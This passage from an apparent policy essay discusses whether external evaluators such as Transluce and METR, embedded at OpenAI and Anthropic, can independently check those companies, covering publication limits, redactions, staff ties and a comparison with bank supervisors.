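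The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because some of the worst risks may arise before a model's release. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions.

No case has yet tested whether evaluators would publish something that badly hurt their host. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, pointing out that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges the ties. But in its first assessment, METR disputed Anthropic's public wording and told readers where redactions mattered, which is some evidence that it can be critical. The assessment appeared a week after METR's access ended, and AP (2026) reported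 the main finding the same day. The public therefore learned the conclusion quickly but could not check most of the evidence.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Bank supervisors also had a poor record before 2008, despite their legal powers. The Fed officials who set interest rates paid little attention to the Fed's own inspectors.
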